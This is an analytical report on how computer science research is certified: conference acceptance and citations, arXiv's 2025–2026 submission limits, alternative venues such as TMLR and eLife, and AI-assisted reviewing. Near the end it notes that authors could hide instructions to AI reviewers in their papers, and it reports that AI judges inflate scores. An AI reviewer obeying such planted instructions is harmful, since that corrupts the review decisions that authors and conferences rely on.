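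Acceptance at a famous venue is also a poor guide to a single paper's impact. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examined ten computer science conferences and found that the ten most cited papers at each received 47% of the conference's citations on average, while the bottom half received between 9% and 17%. CSRankings' claim about selective venues holds better for averages, though the strength of the link varies. *Impact Factors for Computer Science Conferences* (2023) found a correlation of only −0.27 between acceptance rate and average citations across 88 computer science conferences. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found a stronger correlation, −0.59, among computer systems conferences.

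### Does acceptance bring readers?

If acceptance itself attracts citations, the citation counts in all these comparisons can't show that the conference chose well. Tran and colleagues thought this was the case at ICLR 2020 and attributed most of the overall link between review scores and citations to the exposure that accepted papers got.

Their evidence is suggestive. Publicity could explain a citation gap between accepted and rejected papers that is much larger than their scores would predict, but area chairs also read the papers and reviews and may reject work that the scores overrate. Authors are less likely to put a rejected paper online under their own names, so fewer people can find and cite it.

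A cleaner test of whether acceptance itself raises citations would compare accepted and rejected papers that had nearly identical scores and were already on arXiv when the conference decided. If the two groups were cited equally before the decision and the accepted papers were cited more after it, acceptance would probably be the cause. ICLR's public records would make this comparison possible for thousands of papers, but none of these studies made it. The answer matters for careers because, if acceptance mainly brings attention, the citations that follow are weak evidence of the quality of a researcher's work.

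Grant funding is a rough parallel. Wang describes how the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute temporarily relaxed its cutoff and funded 165 projects it would otherwise have rejected. Their citations per dollar were statistically indistinguishable from those of 458 projects above the usual cutoff. Because every project in the comparison was funded, the result suggests that projects near the cutoff were similar in quality but does not show how funding affected them.

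### The case against counting acceptances

Counting acceptances rewards people who submit a lot. In the simulated ICLR 2027, a paper outside the top 32% has a 19.5% chance of acceptance. An author with 20 such papers, the most that ICLR allows, can expect about four acceptances, while an author with three papers, all in the top 32%, can expect fewer than two. A ranking like CSRankings would put the author with 20 papers ahead, unless those papers had many more co-authors.

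The cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar objection to CSRankings in *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), writing that people shape their careers and publications around such numbers because it is rational to do so. Publishing many papers is also a doubtful sign of distinction. Franceschet reports in *The Role of Conference Publications in CS* that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had published about a sixth as many papers as the field's most prolific authors, and that no name was in the top ten of both lists.

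Authors who have time to resubmit also do better. Suppose every author submits a paper up to three times, with the same chances each time as in the simulated ICLR. A paper in the top 32% then gets in 93% of the time, and any other paper 48% of the time. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is in the top 32% by only 1.9, which makes the chance 48%, compared with 58.5% for a single try. A student with one year of funding left may get one or two tries, while an established group can keep resubmitting a paper for years.

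Experienced authors have an advantage even within one round of review. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that 80% of accepted papers had an author it classed as skilled, compared with 60% of rejected papers. Experienced authors may write better papers, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But an employer looking for unknown talent will find less of it in a list of acceptances than the term "double-blind" suggests.

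The most fundamental objection to counting acceptances is that a hiring committee leaves its judgement to strangers who spent a few hours on a paper and weren't asked whether its author would make a good colleague. The committee also depends on rules it doesn't control, as applicants to the Chinese association discovered in March. The more weight employers put on acceptance, the more papers people submit, which in Bergstrom and Gross's model makes reviewers less accurate.

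### The alternatives

Employers who ignore acceptances have to judge candidates some other way, and the easiest alternatives mostly favour people who are already well placed. A degree from a famous university depends on an admissions decision from years earlier. Recommendation letters help applicants whose advisers are well known. Social media follower counts measure the size of an audience, and even citations partly measure attention. Feldman and colleagues found that papers posted early on arXiv collect many more citations. Citations also accumulate too slowly to help a student whose best paper is six months old.

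A student at an obscure university can still get a paper accepted at ICML without knowing anyone on the committee. Reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, though when they do, elite institutions have a larger advantage. This is the best argument for treating acceptance as a credential, and it holds even if the decisions are inaccurate, as long as they depend less on status than the substitutes do.

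Grant decisions are no more reliable than paper acceptances. Wang cites an analysis of Australian grant panels in which 59% of funded projects would sometimes have been rejected if the reviewers had been different. In another study, of 6,873 grants from the US heart, lung and blood institute, panel rankings were barely better than chance at identifying projects that would produce a highly cited paper. A committee that relied on grants instead of papers would still be relying on noisy decisions, and would also favour senior researchers.

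The serious alternative to counting acceptances is to judge the person directly, which takes time. Britain's Global Talent visa has a route, described in the government's *Peer review* guidance, in which national academies review the application itself. KAIST's dissertation committees do something similar for their own students. A committee with a few candidates can do this, but a company or department with hundreds will probably need a filter first. Acceptances are a defensible filter if somebody then reads the shortlisted candidates' papers.

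Lists of approved venues make acceptance at those venues hard to replace as a filter. Washington State's list includes 23 journals for AI and machine learning but not *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A student whose department uses such a list has a reason to choose NeurIPS or ICLR even if the journal would review the paper more carefully.

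## How arXiv began to limit what is posted

A volunteer looks at each paper before arXiv posts it, but for most of arXiv's history machine learning researchers barely noticed this step. arXiv tightened its rules five times between October 2025 and October 2026, while monthly submissions rose from about 27,700 to more than 42,000.

### What moderators check

Somebody posting in a subject for the first time needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. They upload the paper, choose a category such as machine learning, and wait for a moderator to review it. arXiv has about 300 moderators, according to Cutts (2026) in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. All are volunteers with the highest degree in their field.

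A moderator can let the paper through, move it to another category, put it on hold or decline it. Moderators consider whether it is in the form of a scholarly paper, whether it contains original research that the field would care about, and whether it seems plagiarised or falsified. They may decline course projects, research proposals and papers that need heavy revision. They don't check proofs, rerun experiments or give authors feedback. An author can appeal, but arXiv sometimes requires journal acceptance before it will consider the appeal.

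Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, calls this "career review" rather than peer review. In an interview for *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* (Singh, 2025), he said that an experienced moderator could usually judge a paper at a glance. Moderators skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and could easily spot a paper that claimed Einstein was wrong without discussing why physicists think otherwise. Language models have made this method less reliable, because a bad paper's abstract and individual paragraphs now look reasonable, and the gaps appear only when somebody follows the argument.

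Rejections had been rising since 2023, and Ginsparg blamed new submitters more than established ones. His son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes, his son had a formatted paper with references, instructions for posting it to arXiv, and advice to register with an institutional email address. Ginsparg was also building software to pick out papers for people to read more closely, based on signs such as the density of the text and the pattern of common words.

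### Four rules before the cap

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers, which argue for a view, without proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. arXiv said it was getting hundreds of survey articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce, 404 Media reported. According to The Decoder, arXiv did not regard this as a new rule because it had never officially accepted either type of paper, though moderators had let some in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, were unaffected. arXiv said it might extend the measure to other fields.

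On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped endorsing newcomers on the basis of an institutional email address alone. A newcomer now needs a person to vouch for them, so the method the chatbot had recommended to Ginsparg's son no longer works. Ralph Wijers, an astrophysicist who then chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, described the change as a response to an increase in fraudulent submissions.

In February 2026, arXiv began requiring a full English text with every paper. Wijers told Physics Today that arXiv did this because moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read and because papers in English reach more people. The rule affects about 1% of papers, but the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called a record. Wijers said the decision had not been entirely comfortable.

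In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output. Authors could still use AI if they disclosed it, and arXiv already held each of them responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted by CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover model instructions to fill in the real numbers. A moderator documents the problem, a section chair must confirm it, and the author can appeal, according to Particle.news. After a ban, the author may post only papers that have passed peer review.

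Invented references are becoming more common, at least in biomedicine. The Next Web describes an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, since someone who deletes the model's notes and checks that the references exist can still post a worthless paper.

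arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, on 1 July 2026 and became an independent nonprofit. heise online suggested that a good reputation now matters more to arXiv because it needs donations. That may be so, but arXiv attributed its restrictions to the volume and quality of submissions, and four of the five came before the move.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send arXiv at most two new papers per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, so moderators restrained only the few who went far beyond it. AI tools have removed that limit. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" to give arXiv time to improve its moderation and work out what to expect of authors who use AI.

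The details determine who feels the cap:

- It applies to the person who submits the paper. Co-authors keep their full allowance.
- It covers all subject categories together.
- Rejected papers count, because moderators have spent time on them. A paper that the submitter deletes before it goes public does not count.
- A paper that arXiv holds into the next month doesn't use up that month's allowance.
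- New versions of a posted paper have their own limit, one a week after the fifth version.

A submitter may also have at most three papers in progress at once, a limit that theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, dates to 2024. It stops people from submitting two papers on the last day of a month and two more the next morning.

ICLR's cap of 20 papers counts every author on a paper, so adding colleagues doesn't get anyone around it. arXiv's cap of two papers a month counts only the person who submits the paper. Ten colleagues with arXiv accounts can therefore post 20 papers a month between them, while a researcher who works alone can post two.

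The growth that prompted the cap had been building for years, then accelerated.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| October 2025 | 27,692 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the cap) | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years after September 2016 and doubled again in the next two. arXiv received 82,515 papers in September and October 2026, equal to nearly 3% of the 2.98 million that its *Monthly Submissions* page gives for 1991 to March 2026.

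Staff and moderators also had to handle almost 9,000 support tickets in September. If the 300 moderators had shared that month's papers equally, each would have had 135, or about six every weekday. That is manageable for someone skimming abstracts, but at fifteen minutes a paper it would take an hour and a half of unpaid work a day.

### Where the extra papers came from

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for the dates at which arXiv's growth departed from its long-run trend. The basic model is

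ln N = a + bt + (month of the year) + (number of weekdays)

where N is the number of papers submitted in a month and t is time in years. A constant b means steady exponential growth of e^b − 1 a year, which was 9% from 2010 to late 2022. Contaldi then let the growth rate change at unknown dates, trying every month and keeping a change only if it improved the fit by more than the extra complexity cost.

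Apart from the disruption of the pandemic, two changes in growth remained. The first came in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and is hard to separate from the recovery after the pandemic. Computer science drove the faster growth that followed, while the number of papers with no computer science listing kept growing at 8% a year until late 2025. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after AI companies released models that could work through long tasks with little supervision. Most of that excess came from fields outside computer science.

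| Field | Growth per year, January 2022 to November 2025 | Submissions compared with that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3% | +26.5% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | +26.1% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | +17.7% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | +12.3% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | +8.8% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% |
| All papers outside computer science | 8.1% | +17.1% |
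| Computer science | 24.2% | +5.5% |
| Machine learning | 17.7% | +5.5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46.6% | −4.9% |
| Computation and language | 44.1% | −21.0% |

The figures for mathematics, statistics and the sciences exclude papers that also have a computer science listing. A minus sign means slower growth than before, not necessarily fewer papers. Submissions in computation and language still rose by 19% over the year.

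Mathematics papers more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, from 3,945 to 8,203. Contaldi thinks the new models help most in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Particle physics offers a test of this because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding, but the evidence is mixed. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6% while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%, but both groups were about 15% above their earlier trends.

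The case for AI as the cause rests on timing and on these differences between fields, and Contaldi did not try to identify which papers were written with AI. Computer scientists are also an awkward comparison group because they may have adopted the tools earlier and more gradually, in which case the trend already includes part of the effect. Contaldi's own paper is a small piece of evidence that the tools speed up research. Under his direction, Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. He estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

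arXiv's explanation of the surge puts more weight on prolific authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. In mathematics, Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to a larger number of authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. Both accounts could be true, since a few people can exhaust the moderators without supplying most of the papers. But a limit on each submitter does little about thousands of people who post once.

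Contaldi also estimated the largest share of papers that the cap could affect. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more papers that month. Only some of those would have exceeded the limit, since a co-author could have submitted the third paper. Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for machine learning, where teams are larger and have more people available to submit.

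### The first month of the cap

arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. In 2025, submissions had risen by about 6% between the two months. The cap may have trimmed the growth slightly or done nothing at all.

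The submission total is an incomplete test, because arXiv mainly wanted to protect moderators' time. If people who used to send ten poor papers a month now send two, moderators could be better off even though submissions rose. The number of rejections and support tickets in October would show whether this happened, but arXiv doesn't appear to have published those figures.

### Slower posting and more reliance on venues

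Dietterich said that good papers can wait "for days or weeks" because of the low-quality ones. Such waits were probably not typical before the autumn. In a sample of about 64,000 papers from 2015 to July 2026, the time between submission and announcement never rose for a sustained period. Half of machine learning papers went public within one working day, and nine in ten within two. In the Computers and Society category, which includes work on the effects of technology, a tenth of papers waited 21 working days or more. The sample ends before September's record.

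A wait of a few weeks is shorter than the months a conference takes, but it matters to authors racing to publish first. According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns a paper's identifier in the month it announces the paper and won't back-date it. arXiv also displays the submission date, which provides some evidence of who was first when a paper is delayed.

Surveys and position papers in computer science take far longer to appear on arXiv, because a venue must accept them first. At a 30% chance of acceptance per round, acceptance takes 13 months on average, and a survey of a fast-moving topic could be out of date by then. The rule also sends more papers to reviewers who are already overloaded, though a few hundred a month is a small addition.

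arXiv therefore now depends on peer review in several places: for surveys and position papers, for authors returning from a ban and for some appeals. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a commentator named Richardson, who called this a "tricky situation" because arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

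### The argument over the cap

In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap misses the people causing the problem. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, while a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters, runs into it. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, authors may also hold back unusual work that a moderator might dislike.

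Avasthi also objects in principle to making the amount of research people can share depend on how much time volunteers have. Under the cap, the fastest researchers reach the limit first. arXiv wants papers that are "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", but Avasthi thinks preprint servers are most useful for small and unfinished results, such as a failed experiment that could save another lab some time. Avasthi would prefer that software do more of the checking, with quick approval for papers that link to their data and code.

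arXiv had answered part of this in its announcement. Moderators' time is scarce, every submission uses some of it, and a common limit shares it out more fairly than leaving each moderator to decide whom to restrain, as arXiv did before. It also presents the cap as temporary, although Avasthi points out that it has set no criteria for lifting it. Cutts, a science journalist, is more sympathetic to slowing down, since publishing more papers is not the same as making more progress.

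Avasthi is probably right that the cap is easy to evade, and the October figures are consistent with that. But it would be hard to build tools that judge whether a paper has anything to contribute. ICLR's software for finding invented references, which is a simpler task, raised so many false alarms that people had to check every flagged paper. Linked data and code would help moderators assess experiments but would do little for a survey or an argument. arXiv would also need time to build such tools, and it gave that as its reason for the cap.

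### Where authors can go

The easiest way around the cap is to have a co-author submit, and Avasthi notes that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap this way. Each paper's arXiv page names its submitter, so somebody could count how often this happens, but nobody appears to have done so.

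Researchers can also post on their own websites, on forums or, if they submit to ICLR, on OpenReview. They used all of these before arXiv tightened its rules, and nobody appears to have measured whether more do so now. The Alignment Forum suits AI safety position papers, but a post there may reach fewer readers outside the AI safety community.

Other preprint servers have also restricted submissions. The Center for Open Science paused submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints, in August 2025 with no end date. SocArXiv now accepts only social science papers and has a moratorium on technical AI research.

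## Other ways to check and certify papers

arXiv now leans more on peer-reviewed venues, while the big conferences are short of reviewers. Some alternatives drop the yearly deadline or the accept-or-reject decision. Others keep the conference but take more of the judgment from authors or from AI systems.

### A journal with two questions

Authors can submit original work to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) at almost any time of year. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor, who does an area chair's job year-round, recruits at least three reviewers. The paper then appears on OpenReview without its authors' names. Reviewers can't see each other's reports until all are in, and authors may upload a revised paper during the discussion, which NeurIPS doesn't allow. The editor then accepts the paper, accepts it with minor changes or rejects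 it, and rejected papers stay public.

Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge a paper by whether convincing evidence supports its claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in it. Reviewers who are unsure whether readers would be interested should assume that they would. They can't reject a paper for using a method that isn't novel or doesn't set a benchmark record. Authors whose claims go beyond their evidence can run more experiments or claim less.

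TMLR judges importance separately, by adding certifications to papers it has accepted. A Featured Certification means the editors think the paper would probably have earned a talk at a top conference. The highest award, the Outstanding Certification, can come a year or more after publication, when readers have had time to use the work.

In 2024 TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision, or 51% if papers withdrawn or rejected without review are included, according to Cho and colleagues. The journal has no fixed number of places, so accepting one paper doesn't push out another. Its decisions may be more consistent than a conference's, because reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, and TMLR reviewers mostly need to spot weak papers. But nobody seems to have tested this by having two sets of TMLR reviewers judge the same papers.

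TMLR papers don't automatically come with a conference presentation. In October 2025 the journal joined a track through which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR let authors present selected journal papers. The 2026 track at NeurIPS has 88 papers, far fewer than the 5,290 that NeurIPS accepted the year before. Of the 88, 64 come from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics* (NeurIPS, 2026).

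In 2024 TMLR was only about a month faster than NeurIPS, and the main doubt about it is whether it could handle many more submissions. It received about 150 a month that year, while its reviewer pool shrank slightly to 2,026 people. Adding a tenth of the 30,709 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 would bring its yearly intake to about 2.7 times the 2024 level.

Recognition is also slow. Cho and colleagues recalled that some universities, including ones in South America and Europe, count only papers in journals indexed by services such as Scopus. Scopus approved TMLR in January 2025, nearly three years after the journal opened.

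### Reviews that move between conferences

ACL Rolling Review separates reviewing from the decision to accept. Authors receive reviews and an area chair's summary. They can then commit the paper, with its reviews, to any participating conference, whose organisers decide whether to accept it. Authors can commit a paper even if its review cycle doesn't line up with the conference, and ACL Rolling Review asks them to use the quieter cycles.

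When reviews carry over from one conference to another, authors can resubmit a rejected paper without waiting for new reviews or taking more of reviewers' time. The drawback is that unlucky reviews carry over too. Suppose a good paper has a 50% chance at each of two conferences. With new reviewers each time, it has a 75% chance of getting into at least one. If the same reviews largely determine both decisions, its chance stays much closer to 50%. Authors can revise and ask for new reviews, but a resubmission then takes as much reviewing as a new paper.

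Moving reviews between conferences didn't prevent the overload of May 2026. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of that month's submissions came from authors with no available publication record. In September ACL adopted the limits it had been considering, and they took effect with the October cycle. The editors will now send out for review only as many papers as they have reviewers for. Each submission has to name a qualified person who will review or serve as a chair, and nobody can be named on more than two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining capacity.

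A reviewer who supports two submissions may have to write up to ten reviews. At three reviews per paper, those submissions need six, which leaves up to four for papers in the lottery. The spare capacity therefore depends on supporters writing considerably more reviews than their own papers require.

ICLR lets each author submit one paper without a qualified reviewer, but ACL refused newcomers a similar exemption. ACL said that most authors on papers without a qualified reviewer were submitting only one, so the exemption would have brought back the overload. Newcomers can instead ask a qualified person outside the author team to review and to vouch for their paper. This option favors people with connections, although ACL has also broadened its reviewer qualifications and plans to match newcomers with mentors.

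### Publishing the reviews without a verdict

In January 2023, *eLife*, a nonprofit journal for biology and medicine, stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. Its editors still turn away most submissions without sending them to reviewers. The journal publishes every paper it sends for review, along with the reviewers' reports and a short assessment by the editors and reviewers. The assessment grades the importance of the findings on a scale from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Authors can revise the paper and have it reviewed again, or declare it final even if the reviewers still object.

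Publishing every reviewed paper with a grade removes the accept-or-reject decision, where reviewers' errors do the most damage at conferences. A harsh reviewer might lower a paper's grade by a step but can't keep it from being published. The grades are still noisy, and editors still make a yes-or-no choice about which papers to review, with less information than a full review provides.

The clearest result of *eLife*'s model so far is that the journal lost its impact factor. In late 2024 Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index and issues impact factors, objected that *eLife* published papers whatever the reviewers found, and stopped indexing the journal in full. *eLife* agreed to supply the index with only those papers whose evidence it had graded "solid" or better, so its grades again serve as a pass mark for anyone who relies on the index.

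ICLR already publishes most of the same kinds of material as *eLife*, but it also accepts or rejects papers, and employers and visa officers use those decisions.

### Many quick judgments before a few full reviews

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes keeping the conference but giving full reviews only to the most promising papers. In this "staged funnel", each submission names one author, regardless of previous publications, as a peer who must do some reading for the conference. The table follows 1,000 submissions through the process.

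| Stage | Who judges | Papers in | Papers out | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of form and basic soundness | AI system | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Ranking of short summaries | Peers | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Full reviews, three per paper | Peers | 300 | 245 | 1,800 |

In one proposal, an AI system drafts a summary of each paper under four headings: the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence for it. The authors correct the summary. Each peer then ranks ten summaries, which takes about an hour, and twenty peers rank each paper. Twenty judgments of a paper therefore take about two hours, the same time the proposal estimates for one full review. Three peers read each finalist in full and check whether it supports the claims in its summary.

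The gain comes from averaging. In the simple noise model, the average of k judgments has a correlation with a paper's quality of

1 / √(1 + v/k)

where v is the review noise. The proposal sets v at 2.45, the value that fits the NeurIPS 2014 experiment. Three reviews then give 0.74 and twenty judgments give 0.94. The quick judgments would have to be nearly seven times as noisy as full reviews (20/3) before twenty of them told a conference less than three full reviews do.

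The proposal's simulations agree with this rough calculation. The table shows how often the conference would accept a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% by quality, and what share of the accepted papers new reviewers would accept again.

| Design | Such papers accepted | Accepted list kept in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Today's three reviews | 74% | 50.5% |
| Staged funnel, as assumed | 95.5% | 72.6% |
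| Ranking of summaries three times as noisy | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| Readers of a paper share some of their errors | 81.5% | 56.5% |
| All peer judgments six times as noisy | 74.2% | 50.5% |

The funnel needs 3.4 expert hours per submission, compared with six today, or as much as 3.9 if the half hour in which authors check their summary is included. Arbuzov and colleagues later repeated the simulation with the higher noise of ICLR 2027. The funnel accepted 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% for three full reviews and 53% for ICLR's actual scale and number of reviews.

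A conference could get part of the gain without a new system if its chairs picked talks by average review score, which they could try next year. In the model, this change would raise the chance that one of the best 0.5% of papers gets a talk from 37% to 66%. The full funnel would raise it to 97%.

The largest assumption is that an author who sorts short summaries judges papers about as well as a reviewer who reads them in full. Nobody has measured this for machine learning papers. The closest evidence comes from ALMA, an observatory in Chile, where astronomers who apply for telescope time each rank ten proposals from other applicants. The observatory has judged over 8,000 proposals this way in five rounds, and the results followed the same broad patterns as those of its expert panels. But ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.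 Telescope proposals are also short by design, while a paper's value often depends on details that a summary leaves out.

Shared error is therefore the most worrying row of the second table. If a summary hides a flaw, all twenty peers will miss it, and adding more peers won't help. The full reviews can catch the flaw later, but only finalists receive them, so they can't rescue a good paper whose summary didn't convey its strengths. The proposal also acknowledges that peers could gain by ranking rival papers low, and that the ranking might favour work that is easy to summarise. Of every 1,000 submissions, 700 would get no written review from a person.

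### Authors ranking their own papers

Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed the Isotonic Mechanism, which uses what authors know about their own work. Authors who submit several papers to a conference rank them, and the mechanism changes the review scores as little as possible to make them fit the ranking.

Suppose an author's four papers have average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author thinks the third is better than the second. The mechanism replaces the two scores in the wrong order with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, the closest scores that fit the author's ranking. The scores don't change if they already agree with the ranking or if the author calls all the papers equal.

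In 2023, ICML asked authors to rank their own submissions, but did not use the rankings in any decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* reports that 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. The researchers picked one review score per paper at random, adjusted it with the rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment cut the mean squared error from 2.57 to about 2, or by 19% to 23% depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

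The improvement in practice would probably be smaller, because conferences average three or four scores per paper, which leaves less noise for a ranking to remove. Authors' rankings and reviewers' scores also agreed only weakly. Before rebuttal, the papers that authors ranked first averaged 4.80 and those they ranked last averaged 4.50. In 42% of cases, the author's lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one.

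Authors may still see something that reviewers don't. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that 22 of the ranked papers had more than 150 citations after 16 months, and that their authors had ranked 17 of them first.

This only works if authors rank their papers honestly. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, Weijie Su proved that an honest ranking is an author's best strategy, assuming each extra point on a paper's score is worth at least as much to the author as the one before. That assumption fails for an author who only wants as many acceptances as possible. Suppose the cutoff is 6 and an author has papers scoring 8 and 5. An honest ranking leaves both scores unchanged, and the conference accepts one paper. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, both papers get 6.5 and the conference accepts both.

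ICML 2026 therefore used the rankings only to find questionable reviews. It calculated how far each paper's adjusted score differed from its original one and told area chairs whether the gap was large, but not which score was higher. The area chairs could then recruit another reviewer or read the reviews again. A false ranking might get a paper more attention, but the author couldn't be sure that the attention would help.

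Prolific authors benefit most, because longer rankings remove more noise. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to even out the benefit by splitting long lists into topics and adjusting each topic separately. For the two authors who had ranked 17 papers each, the original method reduced the error from 2.16 to 1.00, while the split method reduced it only to 1.35. Authors with two papers did slightly better with the split method than with the original. The overall reduction in error was still about 21%.

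Most ICML 2023 authors had only one paper, but 77% of papers had at least one author with several. Xu and colleagues point out that the method can't correct differences between research areas because it compares only papers by the same person. ICML 2026 also included a randomised experiment on how the length of a ranking affects results, which Su and colleagues expected to report by the end of the year.

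### AI systems that help reviewers

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from a trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model commented on reviews rather than papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews, and the model pointed out vague criticisms, apparent misreadings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments. According to *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), 27% of those who received them updated their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative.

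This is good evidence that feedback makes reviews more useful to authors. It doesn't show much about whether feedback improves decisions, since a more specific review can still be wrong about the paper.

ACL Rolling Review has begun a similar experiment with a tool called REVAS, which uses only the text of a review to check whether its criticisms are specific and verifiable. In March 2026 the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews improved by the tool's own measure after reviewers edited them. Because that measure was not independent, ACL Rolling Review planned a larger test that would also look at how often authors complain about the reviews they receive.

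For its 2026 conference, AAAI added an AI-written review to the human reviews of each main-track paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and had no scores, and human reviewers and area chairs still made the decisions. Every paper was supposed to get an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group to test whether these reviews improved decisions.

### AI systems as judges

An AI system can review tens of thousands of papers in days and, unlike two human committees, can give much the same answer each time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the NeurIPS two-committee design with AI reviewers in their paper on *APRES*, a Meta system for assessing and revising papers. They concluded that their pipeline was reliable and argue that AI systems could make peer review less random, but they want people to keep making the decisions.

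But a reviewer can be consistent and wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer's score is

x = s + b + e

where s is the paper's quality, b is an error that the model repeats whenever it reads that paper, and e is an error that changes from one run to the next. If e is zero, two runs agree perfectly. The correlation between the score and quality is then 1 / √(1 + B), where B is the variance of b. If B equals the review noise at ICLR 2027, 4.21, that correlation is 0.44, the same as for a single human review. Averaging a hundred runs of the model would leave it at 0.44, whereas averaging independent human reviewers would raise it.

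Tests against human judgments have mostly found AI judges too generous. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* had GPT-4o-mini judge 11,513 ICLR 2025 papers from their abstracts. When it scored papers one at a time, it identified only 0.5% of those below the acceptance threshold. Comparing papers with each other worked better, but no method was as accurate as rejecting every paper, which would have been right 59.5% of the time. Because the model was small and saw only abstracts, the result is a poor guide to how well stronger models can judge full papers.

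Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar problem outside machine learning. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on research hypotheses that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The AI judges' ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any measure. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. The AI judges also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI ideas an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ideas 4.36.

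Instructions also affect what an AI reviewer concludes. GenReview, a dataset published in TMLR (2025), contains 81,000 AI-written reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, produced with positive, negative and neutral prompts. The AI ratings matched ICLR's decisions only for accepted papers.

Training can reduce these errors. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on scientists' preferences, and it predicted them up to 27% better than leading AI judges and agreed with scientists more than scientists agreed with each other. But it learned what scientists prefer, which may not be what turns out to be right. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable, so the studies show what a conference should test for but not how well today's models would do.

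Authors could tailor their papers to an AI judge, even an accurate one. Zhao and colleagues built a system that searches for review criteria that predict citations, then rewrites papers to score better on them without changing the results. Human experts preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time. If conferences used such criteria to select papers, authors could run the same software before submitting, and high scores would partly reflect who had used it. Authors could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in their papers.

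### Checks outside the venues

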